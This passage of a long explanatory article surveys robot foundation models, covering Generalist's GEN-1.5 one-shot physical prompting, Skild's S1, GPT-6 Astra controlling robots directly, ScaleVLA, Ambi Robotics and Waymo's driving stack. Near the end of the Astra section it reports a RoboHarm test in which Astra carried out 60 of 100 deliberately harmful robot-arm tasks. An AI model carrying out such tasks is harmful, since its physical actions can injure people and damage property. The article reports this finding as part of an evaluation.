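| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns are good evidence for pretraining, because the untrained network was a version of GEN-0. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 has several possible causes, because Generalist used more data and computation but also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. The company says "system" describes GEN-1 more accurately than "model".

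GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts and packed 1,800 blocks without a failure. According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 can't do every task and that some jobs need a success rate above 99 percent.

GEN-1 has never controlled a robot before fine-tuning, so it has to learn both the task and how to use a particular body from the hour of robot data. That is far less than the hundreds of hours behind GEN-0's best results, but each job still needs its own recordings and training, as it does for Physical Intelligence's customers.

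### Physical prompting

GEN-1.5 had been in pretraining for more than eight months when Generalist announced it. During that time, staff tested how few gradient steps, or adjustments of the weights, it needed when fine-tuned for a new task. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands. GEN-1.5 needed hundreds, then tens, and eventually one, and the staff then tried it with no fine-tuning.

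Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* calls the resulting method physical prompting. It works like this:

1. A person does the task once with the handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. A recording of a robot doing the task also works.
2. An operator puts the recording, including both the video and the movements, into the model's context, which holds 30 seconds.
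3. The rest of the context holds what the robot has just seen and done, and keeps updating.
4. The model produces the robot's next movements, at 100 commands a second, as if continuing the whole sequence.

With an eight-second demonstration, the context would look like this:

```
Demonstration: a person twists the lid off a jar      8 seconds
The robot's own recent images and movements           22 seconds
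Output: the robot's next movements
```

The tasks included opening zips, twisting lids off jars and taking money out of a wallet. Generalist compared prompting with very small amounts of fine-tuning:

| Method | Data for the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration in the context | 3 to 12 seconds | 59%, average of ten tasks |
| One gradient step | 1 minute | 66.5%, one task |
| Ten gradient steps | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83%, average of ten tasks |

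On some tasks, prompting worked better than fine-tuning for one to five gradient steps on the same data. Skills learned from a prompt were more brittle than fine-tuned ones, though the robot could recover from some mistakes.

Prompts can also be combined. Given separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did one after the other and added the movements in between. A demonstration recorded in a simulator worked for some tasks, although the pretraining data included no simulation. In some cases, a person could demonstrate the task bare-handed in front of the robot's cameras. The 30-second context limits prompting to short tasks, since three ten-second demonstrations would leave no room for the robot's own observations.

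### The comparison with GPT-3

Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, wrote that researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories had called GEN-1.5 the "GPT-3 moment for robotics". Ted Xiao, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, described learning from one demonstration as a "holy grail" of the field, according to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. Xiao considered GEN-1.5 the best result so far, and it reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time.

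In its comparison, Generalist says that GPT-3 averaged roughly 45 percent across a broad set of language tasks with one example in the prompt, and up to about 65 percent with around a hundred. These figures look more like GPT-3's scores on a single puzzle, removing stray symbols from a word, which were 45 and 67 percent. Brown and colleagues published an average over 42 tests, but warned against treating it as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark.

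The percentages would not be comparable even if the GPT-3 figures were broad averages. GPT-3's score rose because its prompt contained more examples. GEN-1.5's rose from 59 to 83 percent because Generalist changed the model's weights, so the 83 percent is closer to a fine-tuning result.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Guessing gets half the answers right on a two-choice language test, but a robot moving at random will almost never open a jar, so in that respect 59 percent is more impressive than it looks. However, many of GPT-3's tests were public benchmarks on which other systems had scores, while Generalist chose its ten tasks and ran the trials itself.

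What the two models do share is in-context learning that neither developer specifically trained for.

### Why a demonstration might be enough

Generalist offers two hypotheses, both borrowed from research on language models. One is that physical work is "bursty", meaning that unusual things come in clusters. A warehouse worker may handle an odd-shaped part forty times in ten minutes and then never again. To predict the worker's next movement, a model has to rely on the last few seconds, because what it has learned about parts in general helps little. A mix of a few common actions and many rare ones would have a similar effect. Researchers have linked both patterns in text to in-context learning.

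The other hypothesis is that much physical work is repetitive. Someone packing boxes repeats the same cycle, so a model trained to predict the next movement learns to continue it. The model may then treat a demonstration followed by the robot's current view as one finished cycle and the start of another.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the result. The model was trained on continuous recordings, which never contained a break in time like the jump from a demonstration to a robot in a different position. Generalist has not tested the hypotheses. One test would be to train a second model on recordings with the repeated cycles removed and see whether prompting still worked.

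### How new the tasks were

Radical Ventures says GEN-1.5 can learn tasks "not contained within its training data". Generalist claims only that it did not deliberately put the tested tasks into the data. People open jars, zips and wallets all the time, so recordings from thousands of homes and workplaces may well include all three.

If so, the demonstration mainly tells the model which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues raised the same possibility for GPT-3. Generalist compares prompting to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Its fine-tuning results support this interpretation, since ten gradient steps changed the weights by less than 0.15 percent. Prompting would still be useful, because many of the jobs customers want done are ordinary.

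Generalist's best evidence of new behavior comes from fine-tuning GEN-1.5 rather than prompting it. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot could also sweep with a banana. Given a dustpan instead, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. Radical Ventures says the model had never seen these tools before. Generalist says only that, as far as it knows, nobody in the pretraining data used a dustpan this way.

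To check, the company searched descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes for the most similar activities. A search of descriptions can miss a similar movement labelled differently, and outsiders can't repeat the search without the data. Physical Intelligence had the same difficulty deciding which tasks were new to π0.7.

Models fine-tuned to put one block into one bowl sometimes went on to sort other blocks by colour. Generalist had already acknowledged in its GEN-1 announcement that such unrequested improvisation can be a liability, because a robot's actions have physical consequences and customers want different things.

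### Skild's S1

Skild AI, another robotics company, released a model in August 2026 that learns from much longer demonstrations. *Introducing S1* describes robotics until then as "stuck in the BERT era", with every task requiring hours of new data and its own fine-tuned model. The company cites research in which policies trained from scratch matched the best performance of pretrained ones once they had enough data for the task. Skild therefore concludes that the main reason to pretrain a robot model is to let it learn from one or a few examples.

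Unlike Generalist, Skild trained its model, S1, specifically for in-context learning. During pretraining, only a demonstration identified the task. The demonstration could show a different room, camera angle or body from the robot's own, so the model had to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do and how far the robot had got. Once trained, S1 needs only a video, while GEN-1.5's usual prompts also include the recorded movements.

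Skild showed S1 potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making coffee and assembling a kit. These tasks lasted up to ten minutes, and the company says none was in the training data. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after staff started recording the demonstration, not counting 22 minutes spent setting up the scene. In another test, the demonstrator used a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that instead.

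The company also compared video prompts with written instructions, using the same data and nearly the same network for both. On familiar tasks, written instructions did better after 1,000 hours of pretraining (53 percent to 43), but video prompts did better with more data. On unfamiliar tasks, after 100,000 hours, video prompts reached 66 percent and written instructions 9. Skild says this is because a sentence rarely specifies a new movement or a long sequence of steps precisely enough. Both versions and both sets of tasks were Skild's own. The gap might also be smaller on short tasks, some of which π0.7 could do from an instruction.

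The 66 percent is the average success rate per step, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. Mossalgue points out in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that this doesn't show how often S1 could finish a whole job unaided. If each step succeeded 66 percent of the time, independently of the others, a robot would complete ten steps in a row less than 2 percent of the time. GEN-1.5's 59 percent is for whole tasks, but much shorter ones, so the two figures don't show which model is better.

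Skild estimates that a model prompted in words would need fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1 with one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model reached 86 percent. A customer could use a single video to find out quickly whether a robot can attempt a job, but by Skild's figures would still need many more demonstrations to get the best performance.

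## General language models that control robots directly

OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot without a separately trained policy. In simulation it often beats VLAs trained on robot recordings, especially when the hard part is choosing the right object and place. It is much weaker at coordinating fingers and legs, and it computes each command so slowly that most studies pause the simulation until it finishes. Two other designs keep a trained policy: Astra can review the movements that a smaller policy proposes, or researchers can attach a trained action network to a very large model whose weights stay fixed.

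The ability to control robots directly is new for general language models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Astra ranked first among the public entries, while other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2 percent of trials.

### The control loop

In earlier systems, a language model usually picked from a list of prepared skills, such as "pick up the cup", and other software worked out the movement. Astra outputs the movement itself, as numbers. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, describe a simple version called GPT-GEAR:

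1. Astra receives the instruction, the camera images and the robot's joint readings and hand positions.
2. For each arm, it outputs how far to move the hand, how far to turn it and how wide to open the gripper.
3. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles this requires and moves the arm in small steps, rejecting any that break the joints' limits.
4. Astra receives new images and the distance still left to the target, which it uses to choose the next command.
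5. When Astra's output says the task is done, the simulator checks. If the task isn't done, the loop continues.

The control software calculates each target from where the hand is now:

$$p_{\text{goal}} = p_{\text{start}} + \Delta p, \qquad q_{\text{goal}} = \Delta q \otimes q_{\text{start}}$$

Here $p$ is the hand's position in metres, $q$ is its orientation, $\Delta p$ and $\Delta q$ are the changes in Astra's command, and $\otimes$ combines two rotations. One round of reaching for a mug might look like this:

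```
Hand position      (0.42, 0.10, 0.25)
Astra's command    move (0.00, 0.03, -0.05), no turn, gripper open
Target             (0.42, 0.13, 0.20)
Result             hand stopped at (0.42, 0.13, 0.21), new images
```

If the hand is a centimetre too high, the next command might lower it by that much and the one after might close the gripper. Astra's weights don't change, so its corrections depend on the growing record of images, commands and results in its input. A robot in a kitchen would not have the help of the check in step 5.

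Astra can also write a program to control the robot. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having it drive a two-armed robot to a lift and press the call button. In simulation, the task took an average of 1,025 seconds when Astra had only a description of the control commands. It took 437 seconds with files giving the robot's exact geometry and camera positions, and 321 seconds with images, commands and joint readings from one successful attempt. Describing the robot's structure in words did not help. On a real robot, the simulated robot's geometry and a recording from the simulator each cut the time roughly in half.

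With three trials per condition, the exact savings are uncertain, and five minutes is slow for pressing a button. But a robot's maker already has its geometry, so this kind of adaptation needs no new training data.

### Direct and hybrid control

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, by the Chinese robotics company Galbot (Galbot Team, 2026), compared two ways of using Astra in simulation. In one, direct control, Astra issues every command. On RoboDojo, each command covered at most a fifth of a second of movement, so an average attempt took about 155 commands over 31 seconds.

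In hybrid control, Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps of movement. Astra receives the proposal as a series of hand positions and either accepts up to the first 15 steps or replaces them with a short correction. For example, in a disk-stacking task, π0.5 proposed letting go of a disk that was still above the stack. Astra lowered the disk in small steps until it touched the stack, then let π0.5 release it and withdraw the hand.

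| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra, direct | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten one-armed tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, 15 kitchen tasks for a wheeled robot | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| Ten tasks with robotic hands (score out of 100) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

The Galbot team made only 50 attempts per method on each test, or 75 on RoboCasa, so small differences between methods are weak evidence. Hybrid control's four extra successes on RoboCasa could easily be due to chance. The 16 percent for π0.5 on RoboDojo comes from published scores, which the team reweighted to match its choice of tasks and scenes. The team did not run π0.5 alone from the same starting positions.

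π0.5 helped most where it had been through suitable training. For RoboDojo, the team used a version fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks, and it supplied 86 percent of the movement in the hybrid attempts. Hybrid control folded clothes successfully in all five attempts, against two for direct control. On RoboLab, π0.5 had no training on the test tasks, and adding it made the results slightly worse.

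The same pattern appears within the RoboCasa benchmark. On simple tasks from π0.5's training, hybrid control succeeded 52 percent of the time and direct control 28 percent. On longer tasks that weren't in its training, direct control succeeded 56 percent of the time, hybrid control 36 percent and π0.5 alone 4 percent. Astra also didn't always use π0.5 well. π0.5 alone set up a mug at a coffee machine in three of five attempts, while hybrid and direct control both failed all five.

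Reviewing proposals took fewer tokens than issuing every command. On RoboDojo, hybrid control used about 12.5 million tokens per attempt, while direct control used 22.6 million. About 97 percent of these tokens were earlier inputs that Astra had to process again.

### Fingers and legs

Astra did badly when it had to coordinate many joints. The Galbot team had it turn objects in a simulated hand and compared it with policies trained by reinforcement learning for that task alone. The trained policy kept a turning cylinder close to its target angle 77 percent of the time, while Astra did so 0.5 percent of the time. Astra never dropped a rectangular block but turned it too slowly. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and move while the others hold on, and Astra mostly kept its grip.

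For walking, Astra had to describe half a second of a humanoid's movement with 1,625 mutually consistent numbers, which a trained controller then tried to follow. The robot did not reach the goal in any of five successive attempts at one obstacle course. It fell in the first attempt. By the fifth, it stayed upright for 30 seconds and travelled 3.8 metres, but stopped short of the main obstacles. A trained motion planner finished the course in 13 seconds.

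That last 30-second attempt took 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each, for a total of more than two and a half hours. The simulator paused its physics during every call, which isn't possible for a real robot in mid-step. The trained planner needed about 0.08 seconds per call.

Astra did far better when other software handled the movement. Using only short forward steps and turns, it followed written directions through simulated buildings in 46 of 50 attempts, beating every navigation model in the comparison. With a trained controller keeping a humanoid balanced, it completed 50 of 60 tasks involving picking up, carrying and handing over objects. Astra's difficulty with walking is therefore mainly in producing the body's movements, not in navigation.

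### Demonstrations and extra steps

Cai and colleagues gave Astra much more help. Before the tests, Astra studied the demonstrations that benchmarks usually provide for training policies, and wrote a package of notes, reference movements, pictures and small programs for each task. The researchers then supplied this package, unchanged, at the start of every attempt. This is in-context learning with far more preparation than a GPT-3 prompt. The team also let unfinished attempts continue for up to ten times the normal number of steps.

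The study covered 12 benchmarks, all simulated. These are some of the success rates:

| Benchmark | Best published result | Astra, normal limit | Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ (tabletop tasks) | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| RoboDojo (two arms) | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| RoboLab (one arm, no demonstrations) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| DexJoCo (robotic hands) | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
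| Bench2Dex (pairs of robotic hands) | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR (household chores) | 14.8% | 37.0% | not tested |
| LHPR-VLN (long navigation routes) | 5.3% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

The published results used the normal limit, so the middle column is the fair comparison. Even there, Astra often made far fewer attempts than the other models, such as three per task on Bench2Dex compared with 50 for π0.5.

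More steps helped most when Astra could repeat a failed grasp, as in much of RoboDojo. They helped less on long navigation routes, where Astra lost track of its plan, and not at all after a spill. Astra also had trouble detecting whether it had succeeded. When hanging a mug, it judged that the mug was on the peg because the handle and peg overlapped in one camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

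Demonstrations made Astra faster and more successful. On four tasks for a humanoid robot, they raised its success rate within the normal step limit from 71 to 91 percent. However, when Astra was allowed ten times as many steps on a smaller set of cases, it succeeded in 79 of 80 attempts with or without demonstrations.

Demonstrations may also supply some of the finger skill that Astra lacks. On DexJoCo's disk-stacking task, the Galbot team's hybrid system succeeded in five of ten attempts. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Astra alone succeeded in all five attempts with a package based on 100 demonstrations. The two studies differed in other ways too, but Astra may not always need a policy trained for the task if it can use good recordings.

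These packages don't transfer well. RoboDojo has eight tasks with no demonstrations of their own, so Astra used a package drawn from the other 34. Its success rate on these eight tasks was 67.5 percent with the longer limit, the lowest of any group. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which a single demonstration made Astra less successful on RoboDojo.

They also compared ways of combining Astra with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for RoboDojo, all within the normal step limit:

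| Method | Success rate | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Astra reviews π0.5's actions one at a time | 23.6% | 7.7 million |
| Astra reviews π0.5's actions four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Astra alone, with demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
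| Astra reviews π0.5's actions, with demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

Telling π0.5 what to do next did not help unless Astra also checked the movements. This counts against the traditional division of labour, in which a language model plans and a robot policy carries out the plan. Reviewing four actions at a time cost much less than reviewing each one separately and worked at least as well. The results cover all 42 RoboDojo tasks, which is one reason they are lower than Galbot's. A similar system scored 49.2 percent on the official RoboDojo leaderboard.

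The form of the commands mattered as much as which model issued them. Astra's success rate on RoboDojo fell from 15.6 to 9.7 percent when it had to output joint angles instead of hand positions. On BEHAVIOR, switching from joint angles to hand positions raised its success rate from 1 to 37 percent. Direct control therefore depends heavily on ordinary software to convert hand positions into joint angles. This also lets the same general model control different arms without learning each one's joints.

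### Why the RoboLab results differ

Galbot's 98 percent for direct control on RoboLab and the joint study's 57.1 percent come from different sets of tasks. The Galbot team used ten tasks, most of which involved picking up a named object and putting it somewhere. Cai and colleagues used the full library of 120, which also tests more complicated relations between objects and longer procedures. The ten tasks were probably easier overall, since π0.5 also did better on them, with 36 percent against 28 on the full set. They suited Astra particularly well, since it led π0.5 by 62 points on the ten tasks and by 29 on the full set.

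The software around the model also differed. The Galbot team allowed Astra repeat attempts and set a higher limit on the number of decisions in two of the runs. If both set-ups were equally good and the ten tasks came from the 120, Astra would have averaged about 53 percent on the other 110.

Astra's score of 57.1 percent on the full set is the better guide to how it would do on a new one-armed task, and was still higher than that of every trained policy in the comparison. The language-model agent AMP1 later scored even higher.

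### Eight real robots

Cai and colleagues then tried Astra on eight real robot set-ups, ranging from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid. Here it received no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits and camera positions, and in some cases hints about where to grip. Trials normally had a 60-minute limit, and an operator held an emergency stop.

Astra could operate all eight robots, though it had not been trained specifically on any of them. Its success depended much more on the task than on the robot. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded a cloth in two of four trials on one arm, completed nine of 23 navigation and search trials, and failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts on three arms.

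Zhou and colleagues found a similar divide. Astra managed basic pick-and-place on their real robot, but only 40 percent of trials succeeded overall. In simulation, it scored 76 percent on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. It scored 11 percent on a new set of tasks that required moving and turning the hand precisely at the same time.

Astra sometimes succeeded through behaviour that a policy would be unlikely to learn from teleoperation. When one arm held a flower above a vase, its wrist camera didn't have a view of the opening, so Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera did, then inserted the flower. People teleoperating a robot usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings rarely include moving a camera to get a better view.

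The help that had worked in simulation was harder to provide on physical robots. Demonstrations of a new task may not exist, and collecting them takes time. With one pair of robotic hands, Astra failed all three grasps when it wrote its own grasping code and succeeded in all three toy grasps when a person had written the grasping routine. More attempts also risked stopping or overheating the robot. Contact with a table could trigger a protective stop, a finger motor reached 62°C during repeated grasps, and an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90 percent of each run computing.

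Such delays caused problems in a simulated kitchen whose clock kept running. Astra correctly chose to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but the burner did not go off until about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred. In another run, Astra left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while carrying fruit to a table.

General models also don't reliably refuse dangerous instructions, even when they can understand them. Cai and colleagues cite a test called RoboHarm, in which Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful tasks with a robot arm and refused only two.

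### ScaleVLA

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, used a large general model in a way that avoids most of the delay. Their system, from Galbot and three Chinese universities, is a VLA built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with 552 billion parameters. It works like this:

1. The DeepSeek model processes the camera images and the instruction, but only through the first half of its language layers. It writes no text.
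2. A separate action network receives the resulting internal activity, together with the robot's joint readings.
3. The action network produces a chunk of movement by flow matching, as π0's action expert does, in four rounds.

The DeepSeek model's weights stay frozen, so Yu and colleagues could run it once on each training image and store the results. Only the action network and the parts connecting it to the model learn from robot demonstrations, and they start from random weights.

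The researchers compared the large model with smaller image-and-text models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, using the same action network design and the same demonstrations. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the large model succeeded 87.8 percent of the time with 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model reached 85.6 percent with 50. When the researchers changed the objects and surroundings without retraining the models, the large model succeeded 45.1 percent of the time and the best smaller model 31.3 percent.

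The gain may not come from size alone. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 22.8 percent under these changes, while the 2-billion version from the same family scored 29.3. DeepSeek's model also differs from the smaller ones in its architecture and training data. It is safer to conclude that a better general model makes a better starting point for a robot policy. The advantage of DeepSeek's model was smaller on some tests. With hands on two arms and many changes to the scene, it scored 24.4 percent, against 22.1 for the next best model.

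The large model took a median of 216 milliseconds to produce a chunk of movement, compared with 115 for a 2-billion-parameter model. It is a mixture of experts, so it runs faster than its size suggests, but it needed four NVIDIA H200 processors, while the smaller models needed one. On a real robot the delay was 384 milliseconds, including communication, about a hundredth as long as Astra's average call in the walking test.

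That real robot used two arms to plug in a charger. ScaleVLA succeeded in nine of ten trials, and the version with a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded in four of ten. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

The improvement came mostly in lining up and inserting the plug, rather than in reaching for it or picking it up. RT-2's results had suggested that web pretraining helps a robot choose the right object but not make difficult movements. If ScaleVLA's result holds up, a much stronger general model may help with both. Astra's 11 failures with plugs suggest that training on movements remains valuable for such work, but they don't show that ScaleVLA is better at the same job, because Astra was tested on different robots and without demonstrations.

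### What remains for a robot foundation model

If direct control became fast and dependable enough, companies would have little reason to train a separate robot foundation model. A robot's maker would supply its geometry, camera positions and ordinary control software, and customers would use the same general model that writes their code. Astra is closest to that level of control on tasks where the robot can move slowly, the objects are rigid and a failed grasp does no harm. Walking and handling objects with the fingers need faster, better coordinated movement, which trained controllers already provide.

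Hybrid control keeps the robot model but narrows its role. The general model interprets the request, checks the scene and corrects mistakes, while the robot model produces short movements that make contact correctly. A specialist policy might be enough for this narrower role. π0.5 was most useful to Astra after training on the relevant tasks and sometimes hindered it on unfamiliar ones. A robot foundation model would be worth its cost in a hybrid system mainly if it could produce good movements on tasks it had never trained for, which would avoid the need to train a new specialist for each one.

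ScaleVLA makes the general model the foundation and reduces the robot-specific part to an action network. A robotics company would compete on its movement data and that network. It could switch to a better general model when one appeared, though it would have to retrain the network. But Yu and colleagues trained separate action networks for different benchmarks, so their results show that a general model can improve specialist policies, not that one set of weights can handle many robot bodies and jobs.

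The design also conflicts with Generalist's choice to train from scratch. Both approaches could be right, because ScaleVLA's simulated tests used at most about 100 demonstrations per task, a tiny amount compared with Generalist's recordings. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the large model's advantage would last with as much robot data as Generalist has.

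## Robots built for one job first

A robotics company can also start with one job that customers will pay for, then use the data from that work to widen what its robots can do. Such robots usually combine trained networks with hand-written modules. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, are two advanced examples of this approach. Both have begun replacing small specialist models with larger shared ones, much as language companies did, but neither has moved far from its original job.

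### Goldberg's argument

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of Ambi, is a leading advocate of this route. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) accepts Sutton's view that models trained on enough data will eventually beat hand-built methods and produce general-purpose robots. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect the method behind chatbots to produce humanoid butlers and surgeons within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg expects it to take longer, because he puts the shortage of robot data at 100,000 years' worth, and he doubts that investors will wait long enough.

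Working robots could supply the data, but general-purpose robots can't collect it before they exist. Factories have thousands of robots running around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, partly because a welding robot repeats nearly the same movement all day. Goldberg's solution is to begin with a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly don't:

1. Engineers build a robot for that job, using conventional modules wherever these are more reliable than trained networks.
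2. Customers pay for the robot's work, and people help when it gets stuck.
3. The robot records what it does, and the company uses the recordings to improve it.
4. The company uses the same data to develop a neighbouring skill.
5. The cycle continues until there is enough varied data for a general-purpose robot.

One of the conventional modules Goldberg lists is the PID controller, which dates from long before modern AI. It sets a motor's command, $u$, from the error, $e$, between where a joint should be and where it is:

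$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The controller's first term pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, the second pushes harder the longer the joint stays away from it, and the third damps the movement as the error shrinks. Each term has a constant with a known effect, so an engineer can test and adjust the controller without changing the rest of the robot. It is much harder to test and adjust one part of a network this way when the network was trained as a whole.

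### From sorting parcels to stacking them

By August 2025, Ambi's machines had sorted more than 100 million parcels. Over four years, more than 80 machines had collected data from about 200,000 hours, or 22 years, of combined running time, which works out at roughly 500 parcels per machine per hour. Goldberg says a machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, so it probably drops about one in a hundred or fewer. Ambi Robotics' later page *AmbiOS* gives totals of 150 million items and 250,000 hours. It also advertises 99.9 percent uptime, which is the share of time a machine is available, not how often it succeeds in picking up a parcel.

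Ambi trained its first system in simulation, although Goldberg's editorial describes simulation as notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Small errors probably matter less in lifting parcels with suction cups than in most other handling, which would make parcel lifting a good first job.

In January 2025 the company described a larger model trained on its production data. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, in *PRIME-1*, explain that it learned from 20 million unlabelled images, by reconstructing what one camera saw from the view of another. They then fine-tuned it for two parts of the sorting job. One was judging distance from a pair of cameras, which uses the formula

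$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

where $z$ is the distance to a point, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $b$ is the gap between the cameras, and $d$ is how far the point shifts between the two images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a shift of 100 pixels means the parcel is a metre away. Misjudging the shift by one pixel puts the estimate out by about a centimetre, which could leave a suction cup short of the parcel.

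PRIME-1's error in matching the two images was 19 percent lower than that of the model Ambi had been using for six months. Its error in predicting whether a grasp would work was 16 percent lower than the existing model's. So a shared pretrained model beat specialized models even within this narrow job. However, Satish and colleagues measured these gains on stored images and did not report how many fewer parcels the robots dropped.

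PRIME-1 also became the basis for AmbiStack, a machine that stacks parcels. Stacking requires different decisions from sorting, such as where an item will sit securely, but the robot still has to find and grasp the same sort of object. In a February 2026 press release, Ambi Robotics credited its growing data with speeding up AmbiStack's development, though a company's second product would usually be quicker to develop anyway. Ambi now licenses individual skills to other companies and hopes to extend them to assembly, but so far it has expanded only to other work with parcels.

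### What Waymo merged

Driverless cars once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track other cars and recognise a green light. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company calls that design unmaintainable at scale and describes its move to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out how the main one works:

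1. One network combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It outputs a list of objects, along with embeddings, numbers whose meaning the network has learned for itself.
2. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on driving, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can prompt the car to take another route.
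3. A third network uses both sets of outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.
4. A separate validation layer checks the proposed path.

In the older design, engineers could train a pedestrian detector without knowing whether its mistakes affected the driving. Waymo can now pass an error in the final path back through the whole model, so training also adjusts how the model processes the sensor readings. The embeddings can carry details that no engineer thought to include in the list of objects. Waymo kept the list because a person or a program can check it.

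The vision-language model is too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so it only gives hints to the faster networks, which are smaller copies of larger models. Waymo adapts its foundation model into three large "teacher" models, one to drive, one to simulate traffic and one to critique driving, then distils each into a smaller "student". The software in the car is therefore a specialised model made from a shared foundation model, like TranslateGemma or a fine-tuned BERT.

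These are the main parts of the system:

| Task | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Detecting objects, predicting movements, proposing a path | Jointly trained driving model |
| Checking the path | Separate layer in the car |
| Knowing the road layout beforehand | Detailed maps, used as an extra input |
| Unfamiliar situations | Remote staff, when the car needs help |
| Approving major software changes and new areas | Company review against twelve criteria |

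The validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It plays a role like Lean's in mathematics, but it is less independent because it is itself partly a trained system and the driving model supplies some of the signals it uses. If the model missed a pedestrian, the check might miss the pedestrian too. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) introduced the twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases new software or vehicles to the public or opens service in a new city.

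### How far Waymo operates

Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In September Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, based on data from five metropolitan areas. The company did this analysis itself, though it publishes the data and method. By November it was providing more than half a million trips a week in 15 cities, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*, a forecasting page that summarises recent news.

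Robotaxi services can now expand to new cities more easily. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo could sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but that progress would be much slower elsewhere, especially where a city or state had no rules for robotaxis.

Waymo's cars still get a lot of remote help. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September. That is about four for every hundred rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so remote work grew in proportion to driving.

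Freeways have been harder for Waymo, whose hundreds of millions of miles in one job have not made even this close extension of it dependable. Goldberg gave merging onto highways as an example of a related skill that Waymo had gained from its data. But Waymo stopped freeway rides for more than two months in 2026 and resumed them at the end of July. On 11 November California restricted its cars from freeways again, and by 17 November the company had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. Later that week it filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles.

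### Tesla's end-to-end approach

In end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor readings directly into driving commands. Tesla, which relies mainly on cameras, has gone much further in this direction than Waymo. Waymo objects that engineers can't easily tell why such a network made a decision.

In July 2026 Tesla reported that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Waymo's figures show how little that distance can prove. If 841 avoided injury crashes are 82 percent of the number human drivers would have had, the human rate is about 3.8 per million miles. Over 380,000 miles, the expected number, $\lambda$, is 1.44, and the chance of having none is

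$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda} = e^{-1.44} \approx 0.24$$

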